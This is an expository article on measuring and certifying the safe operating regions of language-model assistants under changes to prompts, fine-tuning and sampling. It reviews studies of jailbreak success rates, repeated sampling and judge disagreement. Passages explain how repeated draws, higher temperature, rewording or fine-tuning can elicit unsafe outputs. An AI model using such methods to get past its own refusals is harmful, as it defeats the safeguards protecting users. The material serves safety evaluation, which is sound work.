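# Finding safe operating regions of AI systems under variation in prompts, fine-tuning and sampling

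## What a safe operating region is

The safe operating region of an AI system is the set of settings at which its rate of unsafe outputs is at or below an accepted limit. A setting is a combination of prompt conditions, model weights and sampling options. Developers usually test a system at a handful of settings, and the people who deploy it run it at others. Whether the test results apply at those other settings depends on how far the region extends around the tested ones.

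A furniture shop that puts a customer-service assistant on its website is the assistant's operator. It takes a language model from a developer, writes instructions for it, perhaps trains it further on old support conversations, and sets a few numbers that control how it picks words. The resulting assistant may differ in all these respects from the model the developer tested. It can also change when the shop does nothing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on models that a third party maintains and may update without notice. A safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, holds only for a given context of operation.

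### What can vary

A prompt is the text the model receives. The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions ("You help customers of a furniture shop; do not give medical advice") and comes before every conversation. The user prompt is what the customer types. Either can change the model's behaviour, and a forum post, *Three properties for alignment*, argues that there is no clear boundary between input that defines behaviour and input that is only conversation. Small edits count as variation too. In an example from *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, adding "please" to a prompt produced an answer with 35% word overlap with the original, and adding a full stop produced one with 33%. Chance may explain part of the difference, since a model that samples its words also gives different answers to an identical prompt.

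The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as the shop's old conversations. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant that needs less computing power. It leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, which it trains: W′ = W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training so few numbers does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. According to NC State researchers, earlier research shows that training a model on a business's own data can weaken its safety. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which this happened even with data that looked harmless.

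Sampling options govern how the software turns the model's scores into text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Raising the temperature T flattens the probabilities, and lowering it sharpens them. Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, and at T = 1 the probability of a refusal is 0.95 and that of an unsafe answer is 0.05. The probability of the unsafe opening falls to about 0.003 at T = 0.5 and rises to about 0.12 at T = 1.5.

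Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before one is drawn. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p; *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used p = 0.9 in its safety tests. Combining top-p with temperature can matter a great deal for safety, although tuning both can be redundant, according to *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), because they act on the same token probabilities. In the two-opening example, a top-p of 0.9 applied after temperature removes the unsafe opening as long as the refusal has at least 0.9 of the probability, which holds up to a temperature of about 1.34. Just above that temperature, the unsafe opening returns with a probability of about 10%. An operator who tested only at 1.0 and 1.3 would have seen no failures.

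At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Responses can still vary between runs, although *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* says that greedy decoding removes randomness entirely. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to small open-weight models at four temperatures, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the software's random draws) at each. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses for 73.4% of the requests and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%, probably because graphics processors round their arithmetic differently from run to run. Larsen counts each pair of temperature and seed as a configuration. But an operator seldom picks a seed for its safety, so it makes more sense to treat the seed as part of the random variation that risk measures. Larsen's experiment then has four configurations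 per model, with five draws at each.

Fine-tuning can produce behaviour that changing the temperature cannot. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their originals at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. The originals did not match the fine-tuned models' combination of valid outputs and fit to a target distribution at any of these temperatures, because temperature only flattens or sharpens the probabilities a model already has. The experiment did not concern safety, but temperature works the same way in safety tests, so testing the original model at many temperatures cannot replace testing the fine-tuned model.

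### Risk, tolerance and margin

Let s be a setting, x a user prompt and y the output. A judge J, which may be a person or a program, gives J(x, y) = 1 if the output is unsafe and 0 if it is not. The risk for a single prompt is

r(s, x) = P(J(x, y) = 1), with y drawn from the system at setting s.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call this quantity the query-risk, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability. The risk of the setting, R(s), is in the simplest case the average of r(s, x) over the prompts that the system meets. The tolerance α is the highest risk that the operator accepts, and the safe operating region is

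{s : R(s) ≤ α}.

Lowering α can only shrink the region. Setting α to zero usually leaves the region empty, because at any temperature above zero, and without top-k or top-p, the formula for p_i gives every token some probability, so every unsafe text the model could write also has some probability. A sensible tolerance also depends on how many queries the system receives. Angell and colleagues calculate that a risk of one in a million still means one harmful output a day on average for a system that receives a million queries a day.

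Risk in this sense is the probability of an unsafe output, regardless of how harmful the output is. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for monitoring deployed systems, instead defines risk as expected harm, which is the sum over all outcomes of each outcome's probability times its harm. The two definitions are equivalent if every unsafe output has a harm of 1 and every other output a harm of 0. The probability of an unsafe output is easier to measure, but it counts an insult and dangerous electrical advice equally, so a careful operator would set a separate tolerance for each kind of failure. Under either definition, risk depends on the conditions of deployment as well as on the model, as Banerjee and Raju stress.

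The margin of a setting is its distance to the nearest setting where the risk exceeds α. If the shop runs its assistant at temperature 0.3 and the risk first passes α at 0.9, the margin along the temperature axis is 0.6. The full margin may be much smaller, because a slight rise in temperature combined with a slight change in the weights may cross the boundary sooner than either alone. Calculating the full margin also requires a measure of distance that covers changes in prompts, weights and temperature. The distance between two temperatures is their difference, and a matrix norm can measure the distance between two sets of weights, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. Engineers can use margins to choose a point well inside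 the region over one near its edge, a practice they call design centring.

Other fields define such regions in almost the same words. *Exact characterization of ε-Safe Decision Regions for exponential family distributions* (2025), a paper on classifiers, defines the region as the points where the safe event has a probability of at least 1 − ε, so ε corresponds to α. Research on the internals of language models uses "safety region" differently, for a subset of a model's weights thought to produce its refusals. Li and colleagues found that existing methods do not locate this subset consistently. From here on, "region" means a range of settings.

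### Average, most prompts, or the worst prompt

R(s) above is an average over prompts, so it can hide a few prompts with very high risk. Suppose the shop's customers ask 1,000 kinds of question, equally often. At some setting the risk is 0.0001 for 990 of them and 0.4 for the other ten. The average is about 0.004, so with α = 0.01 the setting lies inside the region. It also lies inside if the operator requires that at least 99% of the questions each have a risk of no more than α, but it lies far outside if every question must meet that limit, because ten of them have a risk of 0.4.

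The worst-case region always lies within the other two. Each of those two can contain settings that the other excludes. For example, with twenty bad questions instead of ten, the average risk is still only 0.008, but 2% of the questions exceed α. If the average risk is at most α × η, then at most a share η of the prompts can have a risk above α. With α and η both at 0.01, an operator who relies on the average alone has to bring it down to 0.0001 to get the 99% guarantee.

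Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argued for the middle requirement in image classification, which is robustness to most disturbances of an image. Training for average performance gave brittle classifiers, and training against the worst disturbance could be overly conservative. Even if most prompts stay within the tolerance, the chance that at least one exceeds it grows with the number of prompts. If a share q of prompts exceeds the tolerance and n prompts arrive independently, that chance is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is 63% for q = 1% and n = 100. Jones and colleagues accordingly define worst-query risk as the highest risk among n sampled prompts, which tends to grow with n.

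That is still the worst case in a sample. Someone searching for a prompt that breaks the assistant does not draw from the questions furniture customers ask, so the shop can learn little about such a person from the share q. The average may be a fair summary for an internal tool with a few trusted users, but a public website also needs the stricter readings.

### The judge moves the boundary

The discussion so far has taken J as given. What counts as unsafe depends on the application, as Google notes in its guidance on tuning its Gemma models. It also depends on who or what applies the definition. The judge that takes the least compute is a keyword match, which counts a response as unsafe if it contains no stock phrase of refusal. Other judges are classifiers trained for the task, general language models with written grading instructions, and people.

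Larsen had two language models grade the same 35,005 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Llama 3.1 70B found full compliance in 1,955 of them (5.6%) and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2,915 (8.3%). If the tolerance for full compliance were 7%, this pool of responses would be inside the region by Llama's labels and outside it by Claude's. Counting partial compliance as unsafe raises the figures to 13.0% and 19.6%, so the definition of unsafe matters at least as much as the choice of judge. The judge also has its own settings, such as temperature. Qwen 2.5, at temperature 0, gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and Claude, at its default temperature, labelled the five inconsistently for 9 of those requests.

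Changing the judge can change the shape of the safe region as well as its size, because judges differ in more than strictness. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, for several ways of altering the prompt. For one alteration, the rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under a trained classifier and 2.7% under a language-model judge. Many of the responses counted as successes only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses nor helps. For another alteration, the rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the language-model judge.

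*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 outputs. A dedicated classifier flagged 97.4% of the outputs that people had labelled harmful, while three general language models flagged between 6% and 65%. A safe region drawn using the weakest judge would include many settings that people would call unsafe.

Errors in the other direction can make the region vanish. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passes 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flags 37.9% of safe ones. If the true risk is r, such a judge reports

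0.836 r + 0.379 (1 − r) = 0.379 + 0.457 r,

which never falls below 37.9%, however safe the system. One could solve the equation for r if the error rates were the same at every setting, but the benchmark's own documentation warns that they may vary between attacks, hazards and systems. It advises against reading absolute unsafe rates as precise estimates and grades systems relative to a fixed reference instead. Nor do people supply a perfect standard, since trained annotators also disagree about such responses. A statement about a safe operating region should therefore name its judge along with its tolerance.

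### Estimating, locating and certifying

To estimate the risk at a setting, the shop collects responses there and divides the number of unsafe ones by the total. If 2 out of 400 responses are unsafe, the estimate is 0.5%, which is below a tolerance of 1%. But because the sample is small, a standard 95% upper bound on the true risk is about 1.6%, so the shop has no certificate that the risk is within tolerance. A certificate is a bound on risk that holds by proof, or with stated statistical confidence, under stated assumptions. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the distinction between estimates and certificates explicit. Its method certifies an input as acceptable if the whole confidence interval lies below the permitted risk, and as unacceptable if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval straddles the limit, the method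 needs more samples to decide.

Samples from plainly safe or plainly unsafe settings give little information about where the boundary between them lies, so a search for the boundary should concentrate on settings near it. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) scores each candidate input by the gap between the share of unsafe inputs in its neighbourhood and the threshold, then directs the search towards inputs where that gap is small. This produces a map of the boundary, but the search is not guaranteed to find every unsafe pocket.

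Certifying a region is the hardest of these tasks, because the guarantee has to hold for all of its settings at once. Suppose the shop tests twenty unsafe settings, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. *C-SafeGen* (2026), a guardrail system for language models, bounds the risk at a single setting and then certifies a set of settings by dividing the permitted chance of error among them. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) gives the same kind of joint guarantee for a finite grid of settings, but the risk it bounds is lost accuracy rather than harm.

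A certificate for a grid covers only the points on the grid. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023) assesses a whole continuous range of parameters by fitting a polynomial to the probability of reaching an unsafe state and bounding the error of the fit. In its example, the range passes when the limit on that probability is 0.8 and fails when the limit is 0.6. The pass still allows for exceptions in 5% of the range. Extending a language model's certificate to settings between the tested ones requires a similar assumption about how fast the risk can change. An assumption that the risk changes smoothly would be false for the assistant with top-p of 0.9, whose chance of an unsafe opening jumps from zero to 10% at a temperature of about 1.34.

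## Changes to sampling: temperature, random seeds and repeated use

Sampling options are the easiest part of a setting to change. The furniture shop can move its assistant from temperature 0.3 to 1.0 by editing one number, with the same weights and prompts. If the shop doesn't set a temperature, the assistant usually runs at the developer's default, and defaults differ. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve reasoning models, lists a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 for DeepSeek's smaller models, and 0.7 with a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20 for Alibaba's QwQ.

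### How temperature changes the chance of a refusal

Temperature rescales the scores of all tokens at once, but its effect is easiest to see on a pair of them. Dividing the formula for p_i by the formula for p_j cancels the sum and leaves

p_i / p_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T).

The odds at temperature T are therefore the T = 1 odds raised to the power 1/T. In the earlier example with two possible openings, the odds of a refusal are 19 to 1 at T = 1. At T = 2 they fall to the square root of 19 to 1, or about 4.4 to 1, and the probability of the unsafe opening rises from 5% to 19%.

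Raising the temperature can also make a prompt safer. If the unsafe opening has a probability of 0.9 at T = 1, its odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1 at T = 2, and its probability falls to 0.75. The average risk over many prompts can therefore rise or fall with temperature, depending on how many prompts become riskier and how many become safer. Greedy decoding makes the outcome more predictable, but a prompt whose most probable answer is unsafe will then fail almost every time.

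Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, so a high temperature can shift most of the probability to tokens that are individually very unlikely. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.95 at T = 1, and 50,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.05 equally. At T = 2 the refusal token's probability falls to about 2%, because each of the other tokens becomes more likely relative to it and there are so many of them. Most of those tokens begin nonsense, so a model at high temperature may stop refusing without giving any help, and a judge has to decide how to classify the output. Truncation methods such as top-p and min-p keep the text readable. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the top token's. These methods make high temperatures usable for tasks such as story writing, so a model's safety at those temperatures matters in practice.

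### Many draws from the same prompt

Customers ask the shop's assistant the same questions again and again, and a customer who dislikes an answer can ask for another. If p is the risk of a prompt at a fixed setting, K independent responses are all safe with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one unsafe response thus has the same form as the earlier formula for many prompts:

1 − (1 − p)^K.

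For p = 0.02 and K = 100 independent draws, the chance of at least one failure is about 87%. To keep that chance below 1%, the shop would need a p of about 0.0001.

Two systems with the same average risk can differ in how many prompts ever fail. Suppose that in the first system every prompt has p = 0.01. Then 63% of prompts fail at least once within 100 draws. In the second system, 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, so the average risk is again 0.01. With 1,000 prompts and 100 draws from each, both systems produce about 1,000 unsafe responses. The shop could repair the second system by blocking the ten prompts that fail, but no list of blocked prompts would help with the first. An attacker who repeats a prompt 100 times would also get further with the first system, where this works for most prompts.

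If a prompt fails on each draw with probability p, the share of prompts that fail at least once in K draws is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K over all prompts. This share lies between R, the average of p, and 1 − (1 − R)^K. It equals R when each prompt either always or never fails, and 1 − (1 − R)^K when all prompts have the same risk.

The measured risk from repeated sampling can be well below the upper limit. Jiang and colleagues drew five responses to each of 60 harmful requests from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 35.3% of the responses were safe. If every request had carried the same risk, all five responses would have been safe for about 0.5% of the requests. The actual figure was 15%, so the requests must have differed a great deal in risk.

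The formula also assumes that draws are independent. If outputs tend to fail together, the chance of at least one failure is lower than the formula gives for the same p. At temperature 0, responses may be nearly identical, so the chance of at least one failure in 100 draws can be little higher than in a single draw.

### Repeated-sampling experiments

Larsen also used the 876 harmful requests to measure how often the outcome changes when only the sampling changes. Each of four models gave 20 responses per request, five at each of the temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The Safety Stability Index of a request is the share of its responses that fall into the most common of the judge's three categories:

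SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / 20.

A request with 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers scores 0.45. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8, and says it flipped if its 20 responses have more than one label. The share of requests that flipped ranged from 18% for Gemma 3 12B to 28% for Qwen 3 8B, and the share that were unstable ranged from 7% to 12%.

The index measures how consistently a model responds, whether it refuses or complies. A model that fully complied with every request all 20 times would have a perfect score. Gemma 3 12B was the most stable of the four models but also refused least, in 78.6% of its responses. Qwen 3 8B flipped most often but refused in 92.5%. Stability is therefore a poor guide to whether a setting is inside the safe operating region.

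The number of flips also depends on the number of draws. A request that a model refuses 95% of the time has a 23% chance of flipping in 5 draws and a 64% chance in 20. The fairest comparison between temperatures uses the five responses at each. Across the four models, 5% to 12% of requests flipped at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% flipped at temperature 1.0.

Part of the instability comes from grading. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of requests flipped under the three labels. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as unsafe, and to 11.4% when it counted as safe. More flips did not mean more full compliance. Llama 3.1 8B's full compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of responses, and Larsen suggests this may be because its output was incoherent.

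Larsen recommends at least three responses per request, because the majority label of three agreed with that of all 20 for 95% of requests. Three responses are a reasonable way to find out what a model usually does, but they are too few to check a tolerance of 1%. They reveal a risk of 0.01 only 3% of the time, and a confidence bound requires far more responses. At least one response complied fully for 454 of the 3,504 pairs of request and model, and for these pairs the median expected number of attempts until the first such response was two. That median mostly excludes requests whose risk was too small to show up in 20 responses, so it provides little information about rare failures.

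*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, February 2026) tests the safety of language models by sampling many responses to the same prompt. The method is adapted from reliability engineering, where engineers expose a component to heat or vibration so that faults appear sooner. Broadwater gave 90 prompts from the benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories, to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. Each model produced 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o mini judged the responses.

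For three of the models, the failure rate hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8. For GPT-OSS, it fell from about 8% to about 3%. In a preliminary run of Gemma on other prompts, it rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure, and at temperature 0 gibberish made up 6.1% of GPT-OSS's responses, while harmful answers and missing refusals together made up only 1.7%. Most of the fall for GPT-OSS must therefore have come from fewer incoherent responses.

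The comparison between models depends just as heavily on the definition. At temperature 0, the failure rates were:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3n E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Harmful content, no explicit refusal, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

With a tolerance of 2%, GPT-OSS is inside the region under the first two definitions and outside it under the third. Gemma is outside it under all three. The second definition is strict, though, because it also counts harmless replies to a harmful request if they do not explicitly refuse.

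Broadwater contrasts these rates with an ordinary benchmark run of three responses per prompt, also at temperature 0, in which Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989. The paper attributes the difference to deeper sampling, but more draws make an average more precise without changing its expected value. Under the paper's scoring rule, which gives half a point for a missing refusal, the labels from 100 draws would give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. Some other difference between the two runs probably contributed to the gap. However, extra draws can only lower the share of prompts with no failures, and that share was lower for all four models.

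### Top-p, top-k and reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their answer, so they sample many more tokens per response and have more points at which to diverge. Jiang and colleagues varied the sampling options of two such models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its large model R1. Safety fell as temperature rose. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of requests for which all five responses were safe dropped from 30% to under 20% at a temperature of 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k made no significant difference.

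In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models after further safety training with PreSafe, a method that trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts to reason. The attack success rate rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the largest effect, especially above 0.8 on WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past refusals. Top-p and top-k had milder effects that were still visible at very high values.

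The extra PreSafe training may explain why the two papers disagree. Before it, the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe responses about two-thirds of the time on StrongReject, a standard set of harmful requests, and the unsafe continuations were probable enough to remain after most top-p cut-offs. After the training, the attack success rate on that set was 5.4%. A top-p cut-off removes unlikely tokens, and unsafe continuations had presumably become unlikely, so loosening the cut-off would allow some of them again. Neither paper tested this explanation. The papers also used different judges (Llama Guard for Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini for Chen and colleagues), and Jiang and colleagues ran their repeated-sampling tests on only 50 and 60 requests, so they could easily have missed a mild effect. An operator with a well-trained model would do better to test top-p than to assume it is harmless.

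Whether the model reasons at all mattered much more than any of the three options. When Jiang and colleagues inserted an empty chain of thought, which made the 7-billion-parameter model answer at once, the share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 35.3% to 99.3%. Forcing it to reason for longer raised the share only to 45.0%. But in tests by Chen and colleagues, turning reasoning off lowered the same model's score on a mathematics competition from 50.0% to 19.3%. A shop that tests its assistant without reasoning and later turns reasoning on to get better answers could therefore leave the safe region without changing the temperature.

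These figures come from small or old models. Larsen's models have 7 to 12 billion parameters and were released between July 2024 and April 2025. The two DeepSeek models date from January 2025, and Broadwater's one large commercial model, GPT-4o, dates from May 2024. Model size greatly affects risk. On the same requests, the full R1 model, with 671 billion parameters, gave safe responses 93.7% of the time, compared with 35.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The arithmetic of temperature and repeated draws also applies to 2026 frontier models, but the failure rates measured here probably do not.

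### Keeping refusals at high temperature

An operator who wants varied writing and steady refusals could generate each response greedily first, and sample at high temperature only if the greedy response is not a refusal. This nearly doubles the waiting time. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) shortens the first step. The software decodes greedily and compares the text so far with a list of known refusal openings. As soon as the text no longer matches any of them, the software discards it and samples a new response at the chosen temperature. If the text still matches when the response ends, it is returned as the refusal.

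A few tokens are usually enough to identify a refusal, because models refuse in much the same words. In one test set, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 91 harmful requests under greedy decoding and began 87 of those refusals with "I'm sorry, but I". The discarded text does not influence the new response, so every prompt that passes the check gets exactly the same response distribution as under ordinary sampling.

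Howard and colleagues tested the method on seven models with up to 27 billion parameters, some of them from 2026, using 2,650 prompts and ten seeds per temperature. At a temperature of 2.0, ordinary sampling kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals the models gave under greedy decoding, and the gated version kept 98.3%. The gain was larger over repeated draws. Ordinary sampling produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten draws for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts a model had refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model. The gate reduced this to between 1.5% and 11.9%. For prompts the model answered, the median waiting time rose by 2.2% to 4.3%.

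The remaining failures depend on the list of openings. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the check missed 20% of greedy refusals, usually because the model had worded them differently from the openings on the list. The model still refused many of these prompts when the software sampled again, so only 4.3% of its greedy refusals were lost. For Llama 3.1 8B, the check missed 2.5%, and 1.1% were lost.

When the model refuses a prompt under greedy decoding, the gate keeps the risk close to its value at temperature 0, however high the operator sets the temperature. It gives no protection when the greedy answer is already harmful. It also does not cover prompts with a harmless greedy answer, for which 0.7% to 1.4% of ordinary samples at temperature 2.0 were harmful. Because the gate also preserves mistaken refusals of innocent requests, which made up part of the test, preserving refusals is only a rough measure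 of safety. Howard and colleagues describe their result as empirical, without a formal guarantee.

### Speculative decoding at temperature zero

Operators also speed up token generation with methods such as speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together instead of generating them one by one. The shop's assistant might then run with a draft model that nobody has tested for safety.

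With strict checking, the draft model should not change the output probabilities. Let q(x) be the draft model's probability for a token x and p(x) the main model's. The software accepts a proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Acceptance produces x with probability min(p(x), q(x)), and replacement adds max(0, p(x) − q(x)). These sum to p(x), so each token has the same probability as it would if the main model ran alone. A looser rule called typical acceptance gains speed by keeping more of the draft model's tokens, but it does not guarantee the same probabilities.

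Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested both rules with greedy decoding on three pairs of Llama and Qwen models, whose main models had at most 3 billion parameters. Under strict checking, 90.7% of 2,859 outputs matched those of the main model alone byte for byte. The rest differed because of rounding, and ten outputs changed their safety label. The tests found no significant change under typical acceptance either.

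The most demanding test used a draft model that Kadadekar had trained to prefer harmful answers. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, while the original draft model refused 93%. When each was used as the draft for an unchanged main model, the outputs were identical in all 4,006 cases. Changing the number format of the calculations altered roughly half of the outputs, but no safety rate moved by more than 2.7 points. The evidence for this last result is weaker because the tests could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 7 to 8 points within a model pair.

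Kadadekar also found that changing the seed had no effect at temperature 0, whereas Larsen found that responses varied from run to run. Batching probably explains the difference. Larsen processed requests in batches of 32, which can change the order of the arithmetic and hence the rounding, while Kadadekar apparently sent them one at a time. If so, an assistant that gives repeatable answers when tested under light traffic could become less repeatable under heavy traffic.

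The result does not extend to temperatures above zero, where typical acceptance could let a draft model's preferences affect the output. Kadadekar ran a 70-billion-parameter model with a draft model, and it refused 83.9% of harmful requests, but there was no run without the draft model for comparison.

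## Changes to prompts: wording, context and conversation

Prompts have no order like that of temperatures, where a developer who has tested 0.3 and 1.0 can at least say that 0.7 lies between them. Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's assistant, "How do I fix this bookcase so it can't fall on a child?" Deleting the last two characters of "can't" reverses the request. Another customer might ask, "We have a toddler. What's the safest way to attach tall shelves to a wall?" This shares hardly any words with the first question but calls for the same answer. The prompts included in a region around the first question therefore depend heavily on which of these changes counts as small.

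### Three ways to define nearby prompts

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters or words that turns one text into another. It is easy to compute and suits typing errors, but it puts the reversed bookcase question at a distance of 2 and the toddler question dozens of edits away. Even a small edit distance allows far too many prompts to test. The bookcase question has 55 characters, and replacing exactly five of them with other printable characters gives about 2.6 × 10^16 different strings, nearly all of them misspelled.

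Embeddings come closer to meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a vector Φ(x), a list of numbers, so that texts with similar uses get similar vectors. The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

cos(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′) / (‖Φ(x)‖ ‖Φ(x′)‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Paraphrases usually score high, but so can opposites, because they occur in similar contexts. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, looked up the nearest neighbours of ordinary words in GloVe, an embedding built from counts of which words occur together. The second-nearest neighbour of "write" was "read", and that of "character" was "protagonist". In a programming task, either replacement could change what the program should do. Embeddings of whole sentences take context into account, but they still give no particular distance at which the meaning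 changes.

Instead of using distance, a tester can define a region with a rule that specifies exactly which prompts belong to it. This family of prompts might contain every version of a question with a different product name, its translations into five languages, or the same question after ten turns of unrelated conversation. If the rule also gives each prompt a probability, the tester can seek a statistical certificate for the whole family. System prompts can form a family too, although their effect may differ between sets of weights. Someone still has to decide whether the family resembles what customers will type. Two testers with different rules will measure different regions, even if they use the same model and the same judge.

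### The smallest shift that causes a stated loss

In *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Liu, Li and colleagues extend the idea of a margin to a whole set of test questions. They look for the smallest change to the set that makes the model's failure rate reach a chosen threshold τ.

The set can change in two ways. A question x can become a rewording x′, and its weight w can rise or fall, as if customers had begun to ask it more or less often. All weights start at 1, and their average must stay at 1. Each change has a cost, and the criterion is the lowest total:

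D(τ) = min E[θ₁ · w · d(x, x′) + θ₂ · (w log w − w + 1)], subject to E[w · loss(x′)] ≥ τ.

The loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The constants θ₁ and θ₂ set the penalties for rewording and reweighting. This is an optimal-transport problem because it looks for the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty.

Suppose rewording is forbidden, θ₂ is 1, and the shop's assistant fails on 10% of its test questions. To reach a failure rate of 50%, the failing questions must become five times as common and the others 5/9 as common. The size of this shift is 0.5 log 5 + 0.5 log(5/9), or about 0.51. If the assistant instead starts with a failure rate of 1%, the failing questions must become 50 times as common, and the size of the shift is about 1.61.

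The penalty for a rewording depends on its embedding similarity to the original and on the ratio of their lengths in tokens. GPT-4 also checks whether the two versions ask the same question, and the penalty is infinite if they do not. The criterion therefore combines a distance with membership in a family of prompts that ask the same question. The published formula appears to contain an error, because it multiplies the length ratio by cosine similarity, which would give a smaller penalty to rewordings that are less similar to the original. The paper's explanation describes the opposite, so a working version needs a term such as 1 − cos(x, x′).

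Computing D(τ) exactly would require minimising over all possible rewordings, which nobody can do. Liu, Li and colleagues instead had one language model propose harder versions of each question in repeated rounds, while GPT-4 checked whether the tested model failed on them. This search may miss a smaller change in wording that also causes failure, so the computed D(τ) can overstate a model's stability.

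They used the criterion to test open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters for safety and correctness. The safety test used 330 forbidden questions and counted any jailbroken answer as a failure. It excluded the Llama 2 models because the search could hardly jailbreak them. The correctness test used 1,000 general questions. The ranking of the models changed with the two penalties and with τ, so a model that is comparatively stable when customers change their wording can be comparatively unstable when they change what they ask about.

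### Two radii around one task

Paul and colleagues study how single prompts hold up under natural variation in use, which they call operational robustness, as opposed to adversarial robustness, which concerns attacks. In their code generation example, a programmer describes a task in English, and the researchers measure how much the wording can change before the model writes a different program.

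Let t be the original description and ‖x, t‖ the distance from t to a rewording x. The minimal distance to failure, Δ, is the distance of the closest rewording that fails. To define the other radius, they call a rewording safe if it does not fail and no closer rewording fails either. The maximal safe distance, ∇, is the distance of the farthest safe rewording. Their first theorem orders the two radii:

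∇ ≤ Δ.

The proof is by contradiction. If a safe rewording were farther from t than Δ, the failing rewording at distance Δ would be closer to t, which contradicts the definition of safe. A second theorem is that no rewording's distance from t lies strictly between ∇ and Δ. Neither such a rewording nor any closer one could fail, because all of them would be closer to t than Δ. The rewording would therefore be safe, so ∇ would be at least its distance from t, which contradicts the assumption that it is farther away than ∇.

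The two radii, ∇ and Δ, are equal for temperature because there is always another value between any two, but they can differ for text because there are gaps between the available rewordings. If the rewordings lie at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.35 and only the last one fails, ∇ is 0.2 and Δ is 0.35. An operator who quotes 0.35 as the margin has no successful test beyond 0.2.

Paul and colleagues measure the radii by replacing words with their GloVe neighbours, sorting the resulting descriptions by distance and running the model on each in turn until one fails. They average both radii over many tasks. The method finds the true radii only if the list contains every rewording in the chosen family up to the first failure, which they acknowledge is difficult, if not impossible, to prove. The radii also depend on how distance is measured, and they compare eight distance measures, including Levenshtein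 distance, cosine similarity and several measures of shared words.

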